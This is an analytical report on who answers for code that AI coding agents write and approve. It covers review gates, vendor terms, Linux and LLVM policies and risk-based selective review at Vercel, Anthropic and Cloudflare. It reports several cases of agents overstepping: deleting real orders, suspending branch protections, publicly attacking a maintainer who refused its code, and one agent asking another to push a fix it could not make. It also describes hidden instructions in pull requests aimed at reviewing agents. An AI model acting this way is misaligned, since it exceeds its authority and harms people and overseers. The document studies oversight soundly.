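| Nobody knows who decided | A record of the session and the decision behind each approval | Session records planned |
| Agents suspend the rules | Only people may change protection, with a log of every change and its reason | Restriction planned, log only proposed |
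| A reviewer approves code that she pushed herself | Approval of the latest push by someone else | Planned, but switched off |
| Merges into working branches lack evidence | A decision on which branches need the rules | Planned |
| A script misreads a check | Read the required check on the exact revision | In use |
| Enforcement fails unnoticed | Calculate the core gate property regularly | Done once, for the study |

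Separate accounts alone are not enough, because GitHub's permission to open pull requests also lets an account submit reviews. Manji therefore suggests listing only people in the code-owners file and adding a rule that requires a code owner's approval. Agents could still comment, review and submit approvals, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule. GitHub's ban on counting the requester's approval wouldn't solve this problem, because it covers GitHub's own cloud agent but not Claude Code sessions on a developer's account.

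A record of the decision is useful only if the agent can't write it. If an agent can add "approved on Manji's instruction" to its own review, that sentence is just another claim by the agent. Manji recommends that the decision come through a channel that agents can't use, such as a login that only the person can access.

This would take up some of the time the agents saved. During the two-week enforced period, someone would have had to approve 71 more pull requests personally, or about five a day including weekends. The lead could share them with the engineers, since each could review the other's work. If he approved all 71 from his own protected login, an auditor could be much more confident that he had made the decisions, but she would still have to ask him what he had read.

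## Who answers for an accepted change

Much of accountability is having to answer questions like the auditor's about what an approver had read. Farrag and Saber use a definition by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Under this definition, an *actor* has to explain and justify their conduct to a *forum*, which can question the actor, judge the answer and impose consequences. The forum might be an auditor, a manager, a court or the other maintainers of a project.

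Accountability in this sense is different from causing a fault, being legally liable for it, or being named in a log. Suppose the agent's rewrite of the shop's tax calculation reaches production and 300 customers pay too much. The agent caused the fault by writing the code. The company that runs the shop is probably liable and has to repay the customers. The code owner's name is in GitHub's log because the approval came from her account. She is accountable only if she has to explain that approval to somebody, such as the shop's owner, who can judge the explanation and withdraw her right to approve changes.

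The name attached to an agent's work also depends on the tool. GitHub's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code posts replies to review comments under the developer's own account, and only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote them.

Bovens's definition covers how people are held to account, but not whether this is fair. The shop's owner could question and punish the code owner for a fault the code owner had no chance of finding.

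### Gaps, crumple zones and vacuums

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* that arises when the operator of a system can't fully predict its behavior. Holding the operator responsible then seems unfair, but the machine can't bear responsibility either.

Reviewing a pull request can narrow this gap, because the code owner can read what the agent wrote before accepting it and doesn't have to predict it. The argument applies better to the agent that deleted real orders, since nobody saw the command before it took effect. Even in that case, somebody chose to leave a production password where the agent could access it, and that person can answer for the choice without having predicted the deletion.

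Madeleine Clare Elish's term *moral crumple zone* describes a different failure, in which the person closest to an accident takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash. If the shop gives its code owner four minutes to review each change and dismisses her after the tax error, her dismissal shields everyone who set up that arrangement from blame.

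*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) explains how a team can end up there while following all its rules. In their definition, a person has *authority* over a decision if the organisation recognises her as the one who makes it. She has *capacity* if, in the time available, she can work out what the change does, why, and how it could fail, well enough to take responsibility for it.

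responsibility vacuum = the decision took effect, and nobody had both authority over it and capacity for it

Romanchuk and Bondar compare the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, G, with the number a person can properly check in that time, H. Suppose a careful review takes 20 minutes and the code owner has six hours a day for reviews, so H is 18. If agents send her 12 changes a day, she can understand each one. If they send 90, G is five times H and she has four minutes per change. Above some ratio of G to H, which they call τ and don't estimate, they expect *ritual review*, in which the reviewer still approves changes, but because the tests passed and not because she understands them.

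After an incident, the explanations then don't identify who is responsible for the change. The code owner points to the passed checks, and the checks relied on the agent's report that it had finished. No one involved both understood the change and had the authority to accept it.

Romanchuk and Bondar say that more automated checks could make this worse, because a busy reviewer will look at the green ticks instead of the code. That is plausible when her time is fixed, but a check that replaces some of her manual work could also free time for reading the code. Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data on which effect is larger.

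They also conclude too quickly that an overloaded reviewer means a general loss of responsibility. Someone with 90 changes and time for 18 could read the 18 riskiest properly. The responsibility vacuum would then cover only the other 72, which might be spelling corrections. Having enough time also doesn't guarantee the capacity to review well, since people in the experiments on silent defects missed many faults without a long queue.

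The definition is still useful because it separates a vacuum from neglect. If the code owner had an hour to read the tax calculation and spent it on something else, she had the capacity to review it, and it is fair to ask why she didn't. If she had only four minutes, it is better to ask who gave her so little time.

### What vendors document and what their terms demand

When something goes wrong, a team may check the tool's documentation or its contract with the vendor to find out who is responsible. Farrag and Saber compared the two. They archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct, including documentation for GitHub's cloud agent, Cursor, Claude Code, Devin and GitHub's own controls, as well as 18 policy documents from seven companies.

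They divided the work into nine events: assigning a task, approving a plan, writing the change, opening the pull request, running checks, reviewing, approving, merging and deploying. For each event, they looked for up to five dimensions of accountability. The table shows their findings for one event, the approval of a pull request by GitHub's cloud agent.

| Dimension | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
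| Authority | Who may do this? | Neither the agent nor the person who assigned the task |
| Execution | Who did it, and under which identity? | Another person |
| Verification | Who has to check, and does work stop until they do? | Another person, if the repository requires approvals |
| Consequence | Who bears responsibility under the terms? | The user |
| Record | What shows that it happened? | An entry for the submitted review |

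A second coder, who couldn't see the original labels, repeated 25 of the decisions about verification and agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa was 0.81 for whether a mechanism compels a check and 0.75 for who performs it. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 13 and 12 decisions, and their confidence intervals extend down to 0.44 and 0.28. Both disagreements concerned GitHub's ban on its agent approving its own work. The second coder couldn't find the rule in the archive because the download of that page had failed.

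Claims that the documents *don't* contain something were much less reliable. Other readers tested eight of these claims and refuted five, mostly by finding pages the first coder had not cited.

### Compelled checks and who performs them

People often describe oversight on a single scale, with a person in the loop, watching over it, or out of it. Farrag and Saber found that this scale combines two separate questions, whether the work has to wait for a check and whether a person performs the check.

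| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| Work has to wait | A required approval by a colleague | Required tests, or Cursor's approval of low-risk changes |
| Work can continue | Advice to review before merging | Comments from Cursor's Bugbot or from Devin Review |

A team can therefore set strict conditions for accepting a change without having a person check them. GitHub introduced Copilot's approvals 16 days after the study collected its documents, and they belong in the same category as Cursor's.

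The two entries in that cell differ more than the grid shows. A required test leaves a test result, while Cursor's product leaves an approval that looks like a person's in the documented records.

Classifying the mechanisms also takes some judgement. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides which actions to block, but Farrag and Saber count the mode as a human check because a blocked action proceeds only if someone manually allows it.

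### Cursor's terms beside Cursor's product

Cursor's terms of August 2026 make the user "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". Under another clause, users who turn on a feature that runs code without anyone's confirmation accept the risk of outages and data loss, and must provide their own safeguards, testing and monitoring. Neither clause mentions a product that evaluates a pull request and approves it.

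So the shop could set a risk limit once, let Cursor approve the page-count fix, and remain responsible for an evaluation that nobody at the shop had made. Farrag and Saber don't consider this a contradiction. On an ordinary reading of the contract, the user remains responsible even after delegating the evaluation to Cursor's own software. But nobody could tell from the approval whether the user had evaluated anything.

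For all four tools, they found no artifact in the documentation they collected that records that a user carried out the checks the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether it was an approval or only a comment, and it keeps the entry for 180 days. The pull request itself does mark approvals, which is how Manji could count his company's, but that mark doesn't show what the approver checked either.

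The finding is another claim that something is absent, so it should be treated with some caution, although two people read the vendors' pages with it in mind. The weakness also predates coding agents. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft, of which only 14% were about defects, so an approval there didn't show that someone had looked for them.

### GitHub's terms for individuals and for enterprises

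GitHub's terms for individuals make users responsible for reviewing, testing and validating any AI output before they use it. The three documents GitHub publishes for enterprise customers with a volume licence contain no such explicit duty. Farrag and Saber searched both sets of terms for 21 expressions of a duty to check, such as "validate". They found nine in the individual terms and two in the enterprise documents, where neither expression imposed a duty.

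The enterprise terms make customers "solely responsible" for any agent they create. GitHub's own agent opening pull requests in a customer's repository is a different case.

Anthropic includes an explicit duty to check in both its consumer and its commercial terms, so the difference doesn't seem to arise because consumer contracts have to spell out duties that businesses are expected to know. Length doesn't explain it either. Sourcegraph, which makes tools for searching and writing code, includes the duty in a 647-word supplement for AI services, while GitHub's comparable 951-word supplement leaves it out.

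Enterprise customers may still have a duty to check. General law can impose one, and so might the Microsoft product terms that GitHub's agreement refers to, which the study didn't include. The comparison shows only what GitHub wrote in these documents.

None of the 18 policy documents assigns responsibility for a particular approval or merge. When the documents use words such as "assignment" or "approval", they refer to things like transferring the contract. If the tax calculation fails, the shop may learn from its contract that the vendor isn't responsible for checking the code, but the contract leaves the shop to decide which of its own employees is.

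### Should whoever accepts a change answer for it?

The obvious rule is that the person who accepts a change answers for it. She had the last chance to refuse it, and she usually knows more than the agent about what her organization needs. An agent can produce an explanation, but it can't lose its job or pay compensation. If nobody answered for accepted changes, people would also have less reason to check them.

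Holding a reviewer responsible for a change she accepted is fair only if she had real power to refuse it and enough time to check it. A code owner whose manager complains about every delay has little power to refuse, even though GitHub lets her request changes. And if she has time for 18 reviews but has to complete 90, she can't check them all properly, however diligent she is.

A common reply is that delegating a task doesn't remove responsibility for it. If the shop's accountant asks an assistant to prepare the tax return, the accountant still has to make sure it is right. Similarly, the code owner can have an agent review the tax calculation, but she then answers for choosing that reviewer, knowing what it looked at, and deciding its verdict was enough.

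A reviewer should be more careful with an agent's work than with a colleague's. Dykstra points out that people often signal the limits of their understanding by saying "I don't know" or passing a question on. Agents tend to sound equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say. Strangers can also influence an agent through the text it reads, which is usually easier than deceiving an employee.

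I think the reply is right, but it doesn't defeat the objection. The code owner is still responsible for work she hands to an agent, just as the manager is still responsible for work he hands to her. If he sends her 90 changes a day, he answers for the workload, while she answers for how she used the time she had and for telling him it wasn't enough. She shouldn't have to answer for every fault, because even a careful reviewer will miss some.

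This also limits what the shop can achieve by naming a responsible person. Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways out of the responsibility vacuum that arises when agents produce more than people can check. The shop can slow the agents down until the code owner can keep up, which gives up much of their benefit. It can make someone responsible for a whole batch or system, so that the head of payments answers for how often the payment code fails rather than for each change. Or it can let software deploy changes and have the company accept liability for the results. Under the last option, no person is responsible for any single change, but this is more honest than putting the code owner's name on decisions she didn't make.

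### When the EU AI Act would require oversight

European law already applies a version of the fairness condition to high-risk AI systems, but not to ordinary coding agents. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Article 26(2) requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A named reviewer who could not judge the system or intervene would not meet that standard.

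Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. Farrag and Saber note that nothing in the Act's classification makes coding agents high-risk.

| Use of AI | Would the high-risk oversight duties apply? |
|---|---|
| An agent fixes the shop's order pages | No |
| An agent helps write an AI system that ranks job applicants | Generally yes for the ranking system, but not for the agent just because it wrote the code |
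| The shop uses an AI system to evaluate its programmers' performance | Generally yes, because of that use |

In the second case, somebody has to be able to oversee and override the rankings. This doesn't require a person to approve every pull request, although the company would probably need good control over its code to meet the Act's other requirements. Other laws and contracts can still apply where the oversight duties don't.

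### Rules for contributors to open-source projects

Open-source maintainers usually have no employment contract with the people who send in code, so projects have to state in their own rules who answers for a contribution.

Linux kernel contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify the *Developer Certificate of Origin*, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add this line, because only a person can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the code has to review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it. An assistant that finds a bug may prepare a report and a fix but must never send anything itself.

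The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* add that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers can ask them to explain the code, demand extra tests or reject the work outright. This is close to what Bovens describes, with the contributor as the actor and the maintainers as the forum.

LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted a similar policy in early 2026.

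| | Linux kernel | LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Describe the tools, the prompts and the parts they affected | Label substantial amounts of generated content |
| Who answers for the code | The person who signs off | The contributor, who always counts as the author |
| Understanding | Be able to defend everything submitted | Read all generated code first, and be able to answer questions about it |
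| Agents acting alone | May not sign off or send bug reports | May not act in the project's spaces without a person's approval |

Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026) reports that Mesa, a graphics project, requires contributors to understand AI-generated code, while the operating system NetBSD bans it. A ban avoids the question of who answers for AI-written code only if contributors obey it, and maintainers often can't tell whether a contributor used AI to write a patch.

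Linux kernel developers had the same difficulty with disclosure. The September 2026 copy of the kernel documentation still required contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag if they had used an AI tool. In July, *Remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (Layton, 2026) had proposed dropping the tag because not everyone used it and it wasn't clear what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, disagreed in a reply that Layton quotes, saying he wanted the tag as a signal for how to review a patch.

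By October, the tag looked like a weak signal. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*, only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in one development cycle carried it, about 10%. One maintainer guessed that roughly 90% of contributors used language models. The first figure counts changes and the second counts contributors, but reviewers could still learn very little from a missing tag. Some contributors didn't know the rule, and others feared a backlash if they followed it.

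The maintainers agreed to drop the tag, and the current documentation no longer contains it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind by then. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, still thought the project needed clear expectations, even if some people would ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that developers should understand what they submit, whatever tools they use.

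Dropping the tag doesn't change who answers for a patch, because the sign-off still identifies a responsible person. The tag helped reviewers decide how closely to look. The broader disclosure guidelines also remain. But reviewers can't tell from a patch whether its submitter used AI or understands the code, and the students who built web pages with an agent often submitted working code that they couldn't explain. Torvalds's standard therefore works only if maintainers ask questions, which takes time they may not have.

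The kernel's developers are partly turning to AI for help with this. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and reports that developers run several models on each patch to try to filter out invented findings. LLVM's policy is stricter and doesn't allow automated tools to post review comments that no person has checked.

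### The Matplotlib dispute

All these rules assume that maintainers can find a person behind a contribution. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun sent a small performance fix to Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then attacked him by name in a blog post, accusing him of gatekeeping, and later posted an apology.

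At first, nobody could tell who was running the agent. Later, an anonymous person claimed to be its operator and described the project as an experiment with little supervision.

The agent had defended its work in public and apologised, so it had shown some outward signs of accountability. But the maintainers couldn't impose any consequence that mattered to it. If they blocked the account, its operator could open another.

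Under GitHub's terms, as Farrag and Saber describe them, a person has to set up each machine account, and its owner remains ultimately responsible for what it does. This case therefore differs from Matthias's responsibility gap. The operator might not have predicted the blog post, but chose to let an agent publish without supervision and can fairly be held responsible for that. However, the maintainers had no way to reach the operator.

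If Shambaugh had merged the fix instead of refusing it, he would have had to answer for it to Matplotlib's users. But he would have had nobody to ask where the code came from, and nobody he could expect to repair it if it broke.

One could reasonably object to refusing code for this reason, since the fix might have met all six criteria for a mergeable change, and open-source projects have long accepted work from people who hide their real names. But a person who has contributed under a pseudonym for years has some reason to answer questions honestly, because they could lose their reputation. A new agent account has little such reason because it has almost nothing to lose. Reputation is still a weaker safeguard than a legal identity, and a patient attacker can build a reputation too.

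A maintainer who wants such a fix can still adopt it. He can check where it came from, test it, make sure he understands it and submit it under his own name, which makes him answerable for the submission and the code. This might take ten minutes for a few lines, but for an 800-line change from an unknown operator it could take longer than writing the code himself, so he has good reason to close the request.

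## When a change may enter without a person's review

A maintainer can close an 800-line request from a stranger, but a company has paid for its own agents' work and wants to use it. If the agents produce more changes than people can read, somebody has to decide which ones people will read. The argument for *selective review* goes like this:

1. Reviewers' attention is scarce.
2. Some changes can do far more harm than others.
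3. A team can tell roughly which ones before anyone reviews them.
4. It can undo many mistakes cheaply.
5. So people should review only some changes, and the rest can enter after automated checks.

### A company whose reviewers fell behind

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

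| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |

IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* also reports the figures in the first two rows and attributes them to researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

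The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Before that, the share of changes that got careful review seems to have fallen without anyone choosing which changes could go without it. He et al. recommend making that choice in advance and keeping track of the code that people no longer review. This is a good argument for selective review, because an overloaded team will skip some reviews anyway.

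The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. He et al. warn that counting reverts misses defects, incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools.

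### Sorting changes by risk

*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes how Vercel, a web-hosting company, tried to tell safe changes from dangerous ones. The company's largest repository holds its public website, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards. Every change used to need a person's approval, and more than half of the approvals had no comment.

Vercel now has a language model read each change's diff, title and description and label it high or low risk. Changes to logins, payments, data, security or infrastructure should be labeled high risk. Changes to styling, tests, documentation and features that are still switched off should be labeled low risk, and Vercel's agent can approve those. Whatever label the model gives, a change to 100 or more files counts as high risk, and code with a designated owner needs a person's review.

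After the change, 671 low-risk pull requests skipped review, and engineers reverted none of them. People chose to review another 513, of which engineers reverted two. Two reverts are too few to show a difference between the groups, which may not be comparable anyway because engineers probably asked for a review when they were less sure of the code. But engineers had reverted 1.7% of all changes before the experiment, so the pull requests labeled low-risk do seem to be safer.

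Skipping these reviews also gave reviewers more time for the remaining ones. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five. Large high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7, and reviewers raised a security concern in 27.2% of reviews of high-risk changes, up from 6.3%. However, they rubber-stamped high-risk changes about as often as before (11.9%, down from 12.4%). The one change that caused an incident had been labeled high-risk, and a person had approved it.

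By Vercel's own figures, the classifier labels 93% of changes that affect data integrity and 92% of security changes as high risk, and misses the rest. Vercel says it prefers false alarms to missed risks, but the classifier labels a change "low" when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. It can therefore miss changes whose danger lies outside the diff, such as a harmless-looking setting that points to a production database.

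### When a mistake is cheap to undo

Teams can limit the harm from many mistakes with a *feature flag*, a switch that turns new behaviour on or off without another deployment. The online shop could put its page-count fix behind a flag, turn the fix on for employees first, and turn it off if the last page came up empty.

This limits the loss only if somebody notices the fault and the change has done nothing permanent. The loss from a fault has roughly this form:

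loss = harm per day × days until someone stops it + harm that remains afterwards

Suppose a fault costs a company $20 a day and leaves no lasting harm. The company loses $200 if someone notices the fault after ten days and $20,000 if nobody notices it for 1,000 days, even though switching it off takes a second in both cases. When the agent deleted real orders, nearly all the harm was lasting, and a revert doesn't reduce that kind of harm.

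### A rule for when review pays

A review costs something every time, but it prevents a loss only if the change has a defect and the reviewer catches it. So a simple rule is:

review pays when p × d × L > c

Here *p* is the chance that a defect remains after the automated checks, *d* is the chance that the review catches it, *L* is the loss if it gets through, and *c* is the cost of the review. The following figures are invented. With p = 0.05, d = 0.5 and c = $50, the answer depends on L:

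| Loss from a defect | What the review saves on average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 = $5 | Skip the review |
| $20,000 | 0.05 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $500 | Review the change |

The break-even loss is $50 / (0.05 × 0.5), or $2,000.

The break-even loss rises when a reviewer catches fewer defects. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026), Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of an agent's dangerous commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%. Approving commands is different from reviewing code, and Anthropic was testing its own product. But if code reviewers caught defects at the testers' rate (d = 0.136), the break-even loss would rise to about $7,400. If d were 0.04, even the $20,000 change would skip review under the rule.

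That wouldn't make the change safe. Its expected loss without a review is 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,000, and an almost useless review hardly reduces it. Even a review with a d of 0.5 would leave half of that loss. If the review would catch very little, the team should find a better check, limit the damage the change could do, or reject the change. The rule compares reviewing a change with not reviewing it, but doesn't show whether the change is worth accepting.

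Misjudging p matters much more when the possible loss is large. For the $20,000 change, the break-even p is 0.005. A team that estimates p at 0.001 will skip the review, and if the true figure is 0.05, it gives up $500 of protection to save $50. For the $200 change, the break-even p is 0.5, so skipping the review is still right even if defects are nine times as common as the team believes. It is therefore safer to exempt a change because the possible loss is small than because the estimated chance of a defect is small. A team can also enforce a limit on the loss, for example with permissions and flags, but it can only estimate p.

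The terms can also affect one another. An AI reviewer that removes the obvious defects lowers p, but the remaining defects may be harder for people to find, which would lower d too. Reducing human reviewers' workload could raise d again.

The rule uses averages, which can mislead when harm is irreversible. Suppose a change has a one in 100,000 chance of containing a defect that would destroy a company worth $5 million. With d = 0.5, a review saves $25 on average, so under the rule the company should skip a review that costs $50. The owner could reasonably pay for it anyway, just as people buy insurance that costs more than their expected loss. The company's estimate of L may also leave out harm to others, such as patients whose medical notes become public.

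The rule also doesn't account for a duty to have a person decide. If the shop has promised its bank that a second person will approve every change to the payment code, skipping that approval breaks the promise even when the code is perfect. A team could add the contractual penalty to the left side of the rule as a separate amount, since the penalty doesn't depend on p or d. But if the team owes customers a decision by a person, or the law requires one, that duty remains even when the penalty for breaking it is small.

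### How the Claude Code team decides

Anthropic's Claude Code team uses a system based on similar reasoning. Anthropic described it in a post on 15 October 2026, which the Japanese technology site @IT summarised in detail. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code.

Before a pull request opens, Claude runs tests and builds the software, and another agent that hasn't seen the earlier session reads the diff. After the pull request opens, the required automated checks run. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate process reviews security. Any unresolved finding blocks the merge until somebody fixes it or gives a reason for dismissing it. A classifier then sets the number of human approvals required.

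| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | 0, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | 1 |
| High | The riskiest code and a few cases that always need two people | 2 |

A second classifier can request another person's review even when the tier doesn't require it, and changes to some parts of the code always need that review. After approval, a merge queue repeats the checks on the combined code. Anthropic's employees usually get new behaviour first, and the public gets it in stages. If something goes wrong, the team can switch off a feature flag or roll back the release.

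The low tier mostly contains changes that can do little damage or are easy to switch off, so it fits the rule well. But if a fault stopped the automatic updater from working, users might not receive the repair, so one approval may be too few for some changes to the updater.

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It tracks human approvals, comments and waiting time, and uses the revert and incident rates as *guardrails*, measures that should not get worse. From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by over 40%.

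The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if the team had merged 1,000 changes in June and reverted 50, doubling the merges and cutting the reverted share by 40% would give 2,000 merges and 60 reverts in September. The reported figures are Anthropic's own, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) points out that nobody has independently checked them. They also exclude faults that nobody has noticed. The team used past reverts and incidents to build the test set for its AI reviewer, so the test set excludes those faults too.

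The reviewer may miss problems on its first reading. On one internal pull request, review and repair went on for more than 50 rounds in one night, and about 59% of the code that the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round. After the team changed its rules for repeated reviews, the share of internal pull requests that passed after one round rose from 65% to 78%. A less careful reviewer could produce the same increase, so the team sensibly also tracks how many known bugs the reviewer finds.

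The team doesn't yet have a circuit breaker that would require more approvals if reverts or incidents rose. According to @IT, the team's engineers want one before they let more changes merge without a person's review. Vercel was more cautious, because it decided in advance to end its experiment if the revert rate exceeded three times the usual level.

Rules vary within Anthropic. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, says that some codebases always need human approval and that people review a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. He estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's claude.ai site.

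Clinton also describes an agent that could investigate incidents but not change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix, and a human reviewer stopped the change. People can therefore be useful reviewers even when they are poor at finding bugs, because they may notice that a change shouldn't be made.

In November 2026, Anthropic began offering customers a similar system called Claude Ship. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) explains that a team writes its approval policy in a file in the repository, and an agent applies it. If GitHub's automatic merging is on, a change can enter the codebase without a person touching it. Spargo's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* reports that the policy can also specify whether a change's author counts as one of the required human approvers.

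Anthropic recommends that most customers first let the agent report its decisions without enforcing them. It also warns that the system may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities, as ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises customers to give every part of the code a human owner and require that owner's approval. A team that follows this advice can't let the agent approve changes on its own.

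### Cloudflare's specialist reviewers

*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, divides code review among up to seven agents, each covering a subject such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings, judges how serious the rest are and posts a single review. The system can approve clean code and block code with serious problems.

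Cloudflare's AI code review system reviewed 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) in its first 30 days, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The median review took 3 minutes 39 seconds and cost $0.98. Engineers can force an approval in an emergency, and did so for 0.6% of merge requests, or about 290.

The Claude Code team's second classifier can bring in a person, while Cloudflare's emergency option lets a person overrule the agents. People rarely used the emergency option, which suggests that the agents seldom blocked work that engineers urgently wanted to merge. This doesn't show how often the agents approved bad code, because nobody needs an override to merge code the agents have approved.

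The prices help explain why companies run AI reviews on almost everything. With the same invented p and d, a $1 review is worth its price once the possible loss exceeds $40. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's more thorough reviews averaged $15 to $25 in the research preview. A $20 review is worth its price once the possible loss exceeds $800.

### Monperrus's case against human review

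In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) goes further and argues that human code review is no longer a necessary part of quality control. He says agents can now serve every purpose of review more cheaply: finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge and keeping a team aware of changes. He thinks it is a dead end to have agents write code and require people to review all of it, because people can't keep up and will approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. He also argues that as agents find more defects, the extra ones a person would catch no longer justify the delay and expense of human review.

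The data from He and colleagues support Monperrus's prediction about overloaded reviewers, and people in the experiments on silent defects missed most of the defects. These findings show that people are unreliable reviewers, but they don't show that agents are good enough to replace them. Much of Monperrus's evidence concerns how many programming tasks agents can solve, and METR's maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the tests for such tasks. AI reviewers have also let through about half of the wrong patches in some tests. Monperrus doesn't give a single set of costs and detection rates that would show when human review stops being worthwhile. Under the rule above, that point depends on the possible loss.

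Monperrus's practical proposal is less radical than his title. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code and changes that depend on requirements the agents haven't been given. The last exception could cover a great many changes. For example, an agent that hasn't been told whether the shop gives free delivery at exactly 50 euros may not detect that it needs to request this information.

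One objection is that the writing and reviewing agents may share blind spots. Monperrus suggests requiring agreement between several models and using specialised models for security, but evidence from agents reviewing other agents' work suggests their mistakes often overlap. Clinton says Anthropic's narrowly focused reviewers don't share biases and blind spots, which is doubtful if they are built on the same model.

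An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in a pull request. Monperrus acknowledges that no defence fully solves this. Vercel removes invisible characters from what its classifier reads and never automatically approves changes by first-time contributors. Such an attack would aim to get a dangerous change labelled as low risk, and the change would then enter unless one of the fixed rules stopped it. That is worse than the worst case Vercel describes, in which one low-risk change gets an automatic approval.

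Another objection is that people will stop understanding the code. @IT reports that nobody on the Claude Code team has a complete mental model of the software, and that the team doesn't think anyone needs one. Engineers who want to understand a part of it have Claude write an explanation, which takes a few minutes. Monperrus also expects agents to explain changes on demand, though he concedes that teams may lose informal conversations and will need substitutes such as pair programming.

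Explanations on demand work well for people who know what to ask and can recognise a wrong reply. The students who built web pages with an agent often couldn't explain their own working code, so they might have struggled to do either. People may also learn how a system works by reviewing its easy changes. If they stop reviewing those, d could decline for the dangerous changes they still review. Vercel's early figures show no such decline, but it would probably take longer to appear.

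### Reviewing the classifier

If a classifier selects which changes people see, somebody has to check the classifier. Its mistakes are hard to notice, because a change it wrongly exempts from review enters without anyone reading it.

An imperfect classifier can still be worthwhile. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, and a defect would cost $200 in 950 of them and $20,000 in the other 50. With the earlier values for p, d and c, reviewing a small change costs $45 more than it saves, so skipping review for all 950 saves $42,750. If the classifier also wrongly exempts 7% of the dangerous changes, as Vercel's does for data integrity, the team misses 3.5 worthwhile reviews on average. Each would have saved $450 more than it cost, so the total loss is $1,575. The loss would exceed the savings only if a defect in a dangerous change cost about $490,000 or more.

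A team can check the exemptions by reading a random sample of the changes that skipped review. If people find no defects in *n* changes, then with about 95% confidence:

share of changes with a defect < 3 / (n × d)

If reviewers catch half of the defects, reading 300 changes and finding none shows only that fewer than about 2% of changes are defective. When a defect could cost $200, skipping the review is right as long as the defect rate p is below 0.5, and about a dozen readings that find no defects can support that. When a defect could cost $20,000, p has to be below 0.005, which takes about 1,200 such readings at a total cost of $60,000.

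The team doesn't need the labor-intensive sample if it keeps reviewing its dangerous changes, because those reviews provide the same evidence. It can exempt low-stakes, reversible changes from review now and decide about the others later. Whoever makes that decision should also have to approve any edit to the classifier's instructions or the policy file, even one the classifier labels low risk.
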